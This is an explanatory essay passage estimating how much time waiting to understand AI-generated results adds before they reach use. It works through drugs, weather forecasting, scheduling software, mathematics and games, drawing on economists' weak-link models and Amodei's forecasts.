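Vaccination spread even faster. In 1796 the English doctor Edward Jenner infected a boy with cowpox and found that this protected him against smallpox. In 1801 Jenner estimated that at least 100,000 people in Britain had received the vaccine. Scientists did not discover viruses until the 1890s.

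On paths like these, understanding took decades but did not delay the treatment, so *f* was zero. They are the best evidence that people can skip understanding, but people remember them because the treatment worked. Doctors also bled patients for centuries, gave wrong explanations for it, and harmed many of them. A modern trial can distinguish a treatment that helps, like aspirin, from one that harms, like bloodletting, without explaining either, but it takes years and can only test a treatment somebody has already thought of.

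### Limits outside the technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply a similar argument to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) and a later guide to that essay. By "normal" they mean that AI is like electricity and other powerful general-purpose technologies. They expect its effects to be profound but slow, even if the models improve quickly.

Slides by Narayanan divide the path into four stages, each with its own speed limit: the invention of methods, the development of products, early adoption, and the adaptation of organisations and laws. He argues that adoption also limits invention, because developers have used up what AI models can learn from the internet and now need experience from real use.

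One example is ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering. Nearly a year after their release, hardly anyone was using them. Use of this existing capability rose sharply only when OpenAI changed the product, building GPT-5 to switch to thinking automatically. Institutions can take far longer to adopt new technology. American air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not replacing it are obvious.

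Narayanan also uses the small share of working hours that generative AI assisted in 2024 to estimate that it raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 per cent. This implies that workers got about a quarter more done in the hours when they used it.

The thesis is hard to test. Narayanan and Kapoor write that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change people's minds about it, so only data on deployment can count for or against it. They also admit that many readers find it almost tautological. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, notes that their account of how people and AI will divide the work leaves out superintelligent AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider incoherent as usually conceived. Someone who expects such systems soon will not find the historical comparisons reassuring.

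### Jones's weak links

The economist Charles Jones makes the argument with a model of the whole economy in which some tasks are weak links, meaning they hold back output no matter how well the other tasks go. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) uses computing as the example. An ordinary desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive, because a person still has to decide what to calculate.

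The speed-up formula is the special case of this kind of model in which the elasticity of substitution between tasks, a measure of how easily more of one can replace another, is one half. It then gives total output, with *f* as a task's share of spending and *k* as the factor by which its supply grows. Software makes up about 2 per cent of American output, so by this formula an unlimited supply of it would raise total output by only about 2 per cent.

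The formula also shows why the large gains come late. If machines could do half of all tasks instantly, output would double. If they could do 90 per cent, output would be ten times its original level, and at 99 per cent it would be a hundred times.

Jones and Christopher Tonetti fitted a weak-links model to American data. According to their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), automation makes growth accelerate, but output is only 4 per cent higher by 2040 and 19 per cent higher by 2060 than it would otherwise have been. They also estimated that if businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, while their existing machines kept improving at the historical rate, about 87 per cent of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would have disappeared.

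That result suggests that using a machine for a step people still do by hand can shorten a lag much more than using a faster program for a step that is already automated.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the gap between economists and AI researchers to their views on weak links. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) replies from the optimistic side. In Jones's fastest scenario, economic growth reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 per cent by then, because he thinks automation will come earlier. The formula cannot show which forecast is right, because both depend on how soon machines take over the remaining tasks.

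### Understanding decides which attempts succeed

The speed-up formula describes a single discovery that reaches use, but most attempts fail. The strongest argument for understanding is that it helps people choose better attempts.

The best data come from drugs with genetic support, meaning that variants of the gene for the drug's target are linked to the disease it should treat, or to a very similar trait. For example, people with a particular variant might get the disease less often. In *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024) matched 29,476 pairs of drug targets and diseases with 81,939 known links between genes and traits. Programmes with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to get from phase I to the market as those without it, and the advantage was largest in phases II and III. For programmes supported by evidence from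 inherited diseases, where geneticists usually know which gene is responsible, the figure was 3.7 times.

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, a company needs 1/*p* attempts on average to get one success. About 10 per cent of drugs that enter trials win approval. Raising that to 26 per cent cuts the expected number of attempts from 10 to about 4. The 26 per cent is slightly too high for programmes with genetic support, because the 10 per cent already includes those programmes, which make up about 7 per cent of the total. Allowing for that, the rates are roughly 9 per cent without genetic support and 23 per cent with it, and the expected number of attempts falls from 11 to about 4.

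Now suppose that a failed attempt takes 5 years, a successful one takes 10, and a company tries one drug at a time. The expected wait for a success is

(1/*p* − 1) × 5 + 10

The expected wait is 55 years at a success rate of 10 per cent and about 24 years at 26 per cent. The higher rate shortens the wait by a factor of about 2.3, compared with 1.2 for instant understanding on a single path. Even if the company spent three years studying the biology before every attempt, the expected wait at the higher rate would be only about 36 years.

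But companies test several drugs at once. If ten start together, any success arrives after ten years at either success rate, but the higher rate raises the chance of at least one success from 65 to 95 per cent. When drugs are tested in parallel, understanding therefore saves money and makes a success more likely, but does not make the first one arrive sooner.

### How far to trust the genetic evidence

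Geneticists found most of the supporting links after the drug programmes had begun. The figure of 2.6 therefore shows how well genetic evidence separates past successes from failures, and companies that rely on it before starting a programme may gain less. The review *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* makes this objection to earlier studies of the same kind. *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?* (King, Davis and Degner, 2019) tested whether genetic evidence predicts later approvals and found that it does for diseases caused by single genes.

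Outsiders also struggle to reproduce the figure because it depends on a commercial database. *ct-validation*, a paper that introduces free software for such comparisons, replicated the result, but it used Minikel and colleagues' data with the diseases reclassified, so it checked the calculation and not the data.

Linking a gene to a disease also often doesn't lead to a drug. For type 2 diabetes, Minikel and colleagues counted 19 genes behind rare inherited forms of the disease or related syndromes, and 4 of them are targets of drugs on the market. Of the 862 genes that large population studies had linked to the disease, only 3 more are targets of marketed drugs. Genetic evidence is better for choosing among drugs that companies are already considering than for finding new ones.

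Using the knowledge also takes time. In programmes that started from genetic evidence, the mean lag from the genetic link was 13 years to the first trial and 21 years to approval. These figures come from different studies, so subtracting one from the other does not give the length of the trials. Companies have taken only about 1 per cent of genetically supported gene-disease pairs into trials.

Minikel and colleagues' figure is evidence that better prediction helps drugs succeed, but it does not show that people have to understand a drug for it to succeed. Researchers often know that a gene is statistically associated with a disease long before they can explain how the gene affects it. An AI model that picked better targets for reasons nobody could understand would raise *p* just as well. The figure therefore supports the human route only where a person's understanding improves on the model's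 own choices.

### Mokyr on techniques without a known basis

The economic historian Joel Mokyr argues that understanding why a technique works helps people improve it. In *The Gifts of Athena* (2002) he calls this understanding the technique's "epistemic base". People can use a technique with a narrow base successfully, but they cannot predict which changes will improve it, so they waste effort on dead ends and progress soon stops. Mokyr thinks this is why inventions before about 1800 seldom led to lasting growth.

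Vaccination and steel both fit the argument that understanding takes most of the time. Nobody produced a vaccine against a second human disease until 1885, nearly 90 years after Jenner's experiment. By then Louis Pasteur and others had established that microbes cause disease. In 1856 Henry Bessemer announced a cheap way to make steel, but manufacturers who bought licences got brittle metal because their iron contained too much phosphorus. Bessemer had happened to use iron with little phosphorus in it. Once chemists knew the cause, Sidney Gilchrist Thomas and Percy Gilchrist could look for a furnace lining that removed phosphorus, and they succeeded in the late 1870s.

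Vane's discovery of how aspirin works helped chemists design painkillers that are gentler on the stomach, such as celecoxib. Knowing the mechanism suggested what to try but did not replace testing. Rofecoxib, another drug of this type, increased the risk of heart attacks, and its maker withdrew it in 2004.

Improvement is possible without theory, however. Farmers bred better crops for thousands of years before anyone understood heredity. AlphaZero got better at chess, and AlphaEvolve found a better scheduling rule, by running large numbers of trials without a theory to guide them. Mokyr was writing about a world in which people had to carry out and pay for each trial. His argument is weaker where a computer can run a million trials overnight, but it still applies where each test needs patients or a factory.

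### Amodei on the returns to intelligence

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), asks how much faster science could go if AI systems were smarter than Nobel prize winners in most fields and millions of copies could work at once. He borrows the economists' idea of marginal returns, meaning how much one more unit of something adds when everything else stays the same. More pilots do not help an air force that has run out of planes. He lists five things that could limit the returns to intelligence in this way:

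- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells grow and animals age at their own pace, and some experiments have to follow others.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead, however clever they are.
- **Human constraints.** These include laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials.
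- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light.

Amodei expects these limits to slow progress a lot at first and less over time, because intelligence can be used to get around some of them, for example by inventing a laboratory test that replaces an animal experiment. He forecasts that AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. He doubts that anyone could get 100 years of progress in one year, because some experiments have to be done one after another.

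His main reason for optimism is that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of the progress in biology. Many of them could have come sooner. Scientists had known about CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, since the 1980s, but took about 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He also thinks most such discoveries do not depend on one another, so researchers could work on many at once.

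This argument is about the number of discoveries a year, and the speed-up formula is about the time each one takes. Ten times as many discoveries would eventually produce ten times as many treatments, but if each still took 17 years to become a treatment, the increase would not appear for 17 years. Amodei's forecast therefore also depends on short lags, and he assumes a drug would take about one year from start to finish. He argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so doctors need huge studies to detect the benefit. He counts nine months for the COVID-19 vaccines, which worked very well, and thinks two would have been enough.

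The assumption of one-year trials has drawn the most detailed criticism. On the Dwarkesh Podcast (*We are near the end of the exponential*), Amodei suggested that better-designed drugs would get through trials in about a year. Ruxandra Teslo replied in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026) that he had confused a drug's chance of success with the speed of its trial, which depends on recruitment and follow-up.

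Teslo gives the example of osteoporosis, which weakens the bones. Researchers can test drugs for it on rats whose bones respond much like those of patients, and 83.7 per cent of phase III trials succeed, compared with about 58 per cent for all diseases. But fractures are rare and unpredictable, so a trial typically needs 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs 500 million to 1 billion dollars. Being able to predict fairly well which drugs will work has not shortened these trials or attracted companies to them, and only two drugs are now in late-stage development.

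Amodei has a partial answer, since a trial needs only about a quarter as many patients to detect an effect twice as large. If the effect doubled, the 36-month trial of 600 patients in the earlier example would need only 150 patients and take 18 months, 12 of them still for follow-up. His estimate looks achievable for drugs with large, quick effects, but much too low for osteoporosis or ageing.

Teslo also points out that AI models learn mostly from data on cells and animals. To predict trial results with near certainty, they would need far more data from people, which only trials can supply. She recommends making small early trials easier to start, as Australia does. An ethics committee approves most early trials there, and the regulator only has to be notified. Industry leaders told her informally that Australian sites can begin about twice as fast as those in the United States.

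Other critics think Amodei is too cautious. On the LessWrong forum, one commenter on his essay objected that he gives no reason for AI to stop improving slightly above the best human level. Another doubted that anyone could be sure most of the bottlenecks would be unavoidable if far more intellectual effort went into them than civilisation has ever spent on a problem. In a footnote, Amodei had already accepted that AI would probably help to build better AI, but he expected other limits to reduce the effect. Nobody has such a system to test, so the disagreement is about how many ways there are to get round a slow experiment.

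### How the balance differs between fields

Whether understanding or later steps take longer depends mostly on how easily people can test an idea. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts AlphaZero, which passed the best human chess players after about three hours of training, with Waymo's self-driving cars, which have been in development for about 20 years. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, but Waymo had to test its cars on real roads.

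In mathematics and board games, a computer can check an answer, so almost no later steps remain. Anyone who wants only the answer can have it at once. For everyone else, understanding it takes nearly all the time, so faster understanding helps most in these fields.

Weather forecasting and data-centre scheduling have good simulators or long records, so tests are quick. Most of the remaining time goes on fitting the new system into existing work. Understanding why a model makes its predictions would shorten that step only slightly, although it could help engineers find faults.

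Drugs for diseases that progress quickly are the most mixed case. Trials and approval take most of the time for each drug, but knowledge of the disease affects how many drugs fail before one succeeds. That knowledge matters more to a small company that can afford only one or two attempts than to an industry running hundreds.

For slow diseases, understanding the disease may be the only way to shorten the later steps. Early measures such as bone density can shorten a trial, but doctors need to understand the disease well before they can trust them. Even then, institutions can delay their use. According to Teslo, researchers spent 12 years getting bone density qualified for osteoporosis trials, mainly because companies held the data separately, few funders would pay and the regulatory process was long and unclear.

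In offices and factories, reorganisation takes most of the time. Managers need to understand their own work more than the technology, as manufacturers did during electrification.

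## How much time the human route adds

Trials, approval and reorganisation take about as long whether or not anyone understands the model behind a new product, so the extra time on the human route comes mostly from the work before those steps. Stating this extra time as a difference, in weeks or years, can give a very different impression from stating it as a ratio, the length of the human route divided by the length of the direct route.

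### The difference and the ratio

The direct route takes time *g* to generate an output, *v* to check it and *s* for the shared stages:

direct time = *g* + *v* + *s*

The human route adds to *e* and *u* the time *b* that it takes to build something from the insight, such as a molecule or a program:

human time = *e* + *u* + *b* + *s*

Here *b* covers only the model's work in generating an output on the direct route. On both routes, *s* includes turning the molecule into a medicine. The term *g* matters for a system such as AlphaEvolve, which tries thousands of programs and can run for weeks.

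The comparison then comes down to two formulas:

difference = (*e* + *u* + *b*) − (*g* + *v*)

ratio = (*e* + *u* + *b* + *s*) / (*g* + *v* + *s*)

The shared stages cancel out of the difference, but the ratio gets closer to 1 as *s* grows. The table shows two worked cases, and all the durations in its first three rows are assumptions.

| | Drug | Scheduling software |
|---|---|---|
| Shared stages (*s*) | 8 years | 2 weeks |
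| Direct work (*g* + *v*) | 0.5 years | 2 weeks |
| Human work (*e* + *u* + *b*) | 1.5 years | 26 weeks |
| Direct total | 8.5 years | 4 weeks |
| Human total | 9.5 years | 28 weeks |
| Difference | 1 year | 24 weeks |
| Ratio | 1.12 | 7 |

The human route adds more than twice as many weeks to the drug as to the software, but the drug takes only 12 per cent longer, while the software takes seven times as long. Patients wait the extra year for the drug regardless of the proportional increase, which matters more to a company that repeats the process many times.

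Half a year of direct work is an optimistic assumption for a drug, since Insilico needed about 18 months to get from a target to the molecule that became rentosertib. If both routes take a year longer than assumed, the totals are 9.5 and 10.5 years, and their ratio hardly changes.

The software assumptions can be checked against two cases. The payments company Klarna ran AlphaEvolve for three weeks on one of its machine-learning pipelines, and the system explored nearly 6,000 candidate programs, according to Nawalgaria. The model in *LAVA* (2024), which predicts how long Google's virtual machines will run, is released with the Borg scheduler and could be updated as often as once a week. With three weeks of direct work and one week of shared stages, the direct total is still four weeks and the ratio is 6.8.

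The estimate of 26 weeks for human work has the least support, because nobody seems to have timed how long people take to extract a scheduling principle from a neural network. The nearest evidence is Google DeepMind's claim in May 2026 that AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for choosing which data a computer keeps in its fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. If "months" means 13 weeks and the shared stages take one week, the human route takes about 11 times as long as the automated one. But those people designed rules without a model to learn from, and extracting a principle from a model might be quicker or slower.

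### The gap in five fields

The next table uses durations from real cases where they exist and marked guesses elsewhere. Each row has its own starting point, so the routes can be compared within a row, but the totals can't be compared between rows.

| Field | Starting point | Direct route | Human route | Shared stages | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Discovery of the target | 9.5 years | 10.5 years (guess) | 8 years | 1.1 (guess) |
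| Weather forecasting | GraphCast, December 2022 | 26 months | More than 47 months | Up to 16 months | More than 1.8 |
| Software | Start of the search for a better program | 4 weeks (partly a guess) | 27 weeks (guess) | 1 week | 6.8 (guess) |
| Mathematics | Start of the Navier–Stokes search | 4 days | More than 12 weeks | About zero | More than 20 |
| Competitive games | Release of strong Go programs, October 2017 | Under a minute (guess) | Up to 29 months | None | Not meaningful |

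The drug row combines Insilico's 18 months with the median of 8 years from first trial to approval. The additional year for extraction and understanding is a guess. The row leaves out animal safety tests, which would lengthen both routes and bring the ratio still closer to 1.

In weather forecasting, the human route would mean finding a new physical relationship in a model and using it to improve forecasts. Researchers have only recently begun to try. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) ran GraphCast on 40 years of weather records and used sparse autoencoders to split its activity into features. One feature tracked tropical cyclones, scoring 0.48 as a detector on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.01 for the best single neuron. Strengthening this feature inside the model made the predicted storms stronger, with physically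 consistent changes in wind and pressure.

Other features followed the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, although GraphCast receives no data on sea ice. That shows how much a model can infer, but climate scientists already knew from satellites where the ice was. MacMillan and Ouellette found that the features they could interpret matched known phenomena, and they described scientific discovery as something to work towards. *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* (2026) noted that researchers had not yet applied such techniques extensively to weather models. The 47 months to November 2026 are therefore only a lower limit, and a low one, since few people were looking.

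Mathematics has the clearest gap because its shared stages are short. OpenAI's agents found the Navier–Stokes proof and checked it in about 105 hours, but mathematicians still didn't fully understand it 12 weeks later. The direct route in mathematics can also take a lot of human time. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that it could set up most of its mathematical experiments with AlphaEvolve within hours. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how mathematicians work with the system, reports, however, that experts spent many months steering it towards valid solutions, because they didn't realise they had left out constraints until they saw its first results.

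The two accounts are compatible because setting up a run is much quicker than getting a useful answer from it. If experts needed six months to state a problem properly and three more to understand the answer, the human route would take nine months and the direct route six, so the human route would take only 1.5 times as long.

For games, the ratio of two years to one minute is about a million, but it is not a useful guide because the rules forbid players to use a program during a match. They can only take the human route.

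### Chains of discoveries

The gap adds up when each discovery depends on the one before it. Twenty linked steps of the scheduling example would take 80 weeks (about a year and a half) on the direct route and 560 weeks (nearly 11 years) on the human route. The human route still takes 7 times as long, but the difference grows from 24 weeks for one step to 480 weeks for twenty.

In software, AI has already helped to improve the models it runs on. AlphaEvolve, which uses Google's Gemini models, found a way to speed up one operation in those models by 23 per cent, which cut their training time by 1 per cent. A single 1 per cent cut matters little, but twenty in a row would reduce training time by about 18 per cent.

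A team ahead of its rivals would quickly lose its lead if it alone took the human route. At 24 weeks a step, a one-year lead would last two steps. For each of his proposals for safe AI, Hubinger asked whether developers with a reasonable lead could use it without losing that lead.

In other chains, the next discovery needs only the knowledge from the last, not a finished product. Suppose ten discoveries about a disease lead to one drug, and each takes half a year on the direct route and a year and a half on the human route. The drug then goes through 8 years of shared stages once, so the total is 13 years on the direct route and 23 on the human route. The human route takes 1.8 times as long, compared with 1.12 times for a single discovery, because the shared 8 years are a smaller part of the total.

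People could also let the direct route run ahead and study each result afterwards. This avoids the delay, but understanding falls behind. If one team took 26 weeks to study each software step, it would have finished only two by week 80, when the direct route had delivered all twenty.

Models also change while people are studying them. ECMWF replaced version 1 of its single-forecast AI model after less than 15 months of operation. An explanation of how one particular model works might be of little use by the time it was ready, although any fact about the atmosphere learned from the model would still be true.

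The direct route can lose its advantage if it builds on unnoticed mistakes. Suppose each step has a 10 per cent chance of a hidden fault that shows only at the end of the chain and forces the developers to start again. The chance of completing 20 steps without a fault is only 12 per cent, so they would need about eight attempts on average, or some 660 weeks. The human route would take 560 weeks, assuming that understanding catches every fault. The two routes take equally long at a fault rate of about 9 per cent.

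The added time depends almost entirely on when faults show up. If tests reveal a fault at the end of the step that caused it, the developers repeat only that step, and the same fault rate lengthens the chain from 80 weeks to 89. Software usually has such tests. A chain of biological findings is closer to the bad case of late detection, because a faulty step may not show up until a clinical trial.

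### What would narrow the gap

AI models might take over some of the explaining. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that models can now explain their moves in English, which makes it easier to learn from systems that play better than any person. In the scheduling example, halving the human work to 13 weeks would cut the ratio from 7 to 3.75, and reducing it to 6 weeks would bring the ratio down to 2. For the drug, halving the human work would save nine months and leave a difference of three months.

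*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes making the model a tutor. A version of AlphaZero that could talk would ask a chess player questions to find out which ideas she almost understands, then choose puzzles and explanations that suit her. This would extend the experiment in which grandmasters learned from fixed sets of puzzles. Nobody has yet shown how much time this kind of tutoring would save.

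*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) tested whether explanations written by AI could teach people a strategy for choosing the most informative examples to learn from. A program learned rules in logical form, and language models turned them into plain English. Participants trained on electrical circuits and then faced two related kinds of problem. One group worked from examples alone, another had the AI's explanations, and a third had short explanations written by experts. The researchers concluded that the AI's explanations were not yet good enough to teach the strategy. Models have improved since 2025, so the result may not hold for long.

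**One insight with many uses.** The gap also narrows when people can reuse an insight. Suppose that people spend 24 of the 26 weeks of human work extracting and understanding a scheduling principle, and 2 building a program from it. Engineers who apply the principle to 20 systems, one after another, need the 24 weeks only once and then 4 weeks for each system, or 104 weeks in all. The direct route takes 80 weeks. The human route therefore takes 1.3 times as long, compared with 7 times as long for a chain in which every step needs a new insight.

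The human route can even take less time overall when a principle applies to many systems. If knowing the principle lets engineers build each program in one week while the direct route needs two, they catch up at the 24th system and are ahead after that. Few insights are likely to be useful for that many systems, but some in science are. Researchers can also share part of the extraction work across problems. MacMillan and Ouellette's method found features for cyclones, rainfall and sea ice without a separate search for each.

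Hubinger's case for microscope AI rested on decisions that are few but important, where it is easy to keep a person involved. The argument also works for time, because many large decisions have a set date. A company that will choose a factory site in a year can spend 26 weeks learning from a model without delaying the decision. *LAVA* describes the opposite case, in which Borg handles 10 to 100 requests a second in each cluster of machines. If a person took a minute over each request, even the lower rate would need 600 people working at once.

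The human route can still work when there are many decisions, because people can understand a general rule once and leave a program to apply it. This is roughly what happened with AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule. The rule was readable code, so extraction took almost no time and the gap was minutes or hours, compared with 24 weeks in the worked example.

If a regulator required a full explanation before any use, people on the direct route would also have to spend the time *e* + *u*, and the direct route would be almost as slow as the human route.

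Rules don't always require an explanation of how a result was reached. Klarna had to meet strict reproducibility requirements in financial services, and AlphaEvolve's three-week run met them, but a result can be reproduced without being explained. The FDA also doesn't ask a company how an AI model chose a drug candidate. In weather forecasting, ECMWF began operating its AI model after running it publicly for 16 months, more than a year before the researchers behind the 2026 interpretability tool called understanding vital for building enough trust to put such models into operation.

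### What would widen it

Faster trials would make the human route look slower without making it any slower. In the drug example, the human route always takes one year longer, but the ratio depends on the shared stages:

| Shared stages (years) | Direct total (years) | Human total (years) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 1.22 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.67 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

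The first row is close to what drug companies have now, and the third is close to what Amodei expects. Companies that doubt his forecast have little reason to skip understanding to save a year, which is a small part of their wait.

Automated laboratories would shorten the checking of a model's outputs. Simulation already does some of this. AlphaEvolve made simulations at the chemistry software company Schrödinger about four times as fast, and the company's technical lead of machine learning said that this lets companies screen candidate molecules in days instead of months. Robots would also speed up the human route, because people have to test insights too. If automation saves both routes five months, the ratio stays at 1.12 with 8 years of shared stages but rises to 1.9 with one year. The difference in time between the routes grows only if automation saves more time on the direct route,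 which is likely because a robot can test a molecule overnight but a chemist still has to do her own learning.

The human route would add the most time for ideas that people cannot grasp. If *u* is infinite, an idea never reaches application by that route. An average that includes only the insights people did understand would leave out these cases, just as averages for approved drugs leave out the drugs that failed.

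In the chess experiment, one concept involved taking space on the board while being short of pieces. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before any teaching, then missed it in a later puzzle on the same concept. Schut and colleagues concluded that the player had probably not learned the idea and might need more examples. They also noticed that in the final round, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but played something else, perhaps because they still trusted familiar strategies more. Learning an idea and becoming willing to act on it may take different amounts of time.

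The concepts in that experiment were also unusually easy to teach, because the researchers had discarded those that a weaker version of AlphaZero could not learn. Some of the discarded concepts were probably noise, but others may have been real and too hard for it, so the few days of teaching are a poor guide to how long those would take to teach.

In the weather model GraphCast, MacMillan and Ouellette found features that followed the model's own grid of points rather than the weather, and called them spurious and potentially undesirable. *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models* (Gu and Last, 2026) reports that switching off one such feature increased the model's errors worldwide in forecasting the height at which the air reaches a given pressure. The feature has no conventional physical meaning, and it may be a computational trick that would teach people nothing about the atmosphere.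 But without it, a forecaster who used only the parts of the model that people can interpret would probably get worse forecasts, however long she spent studying those parts.
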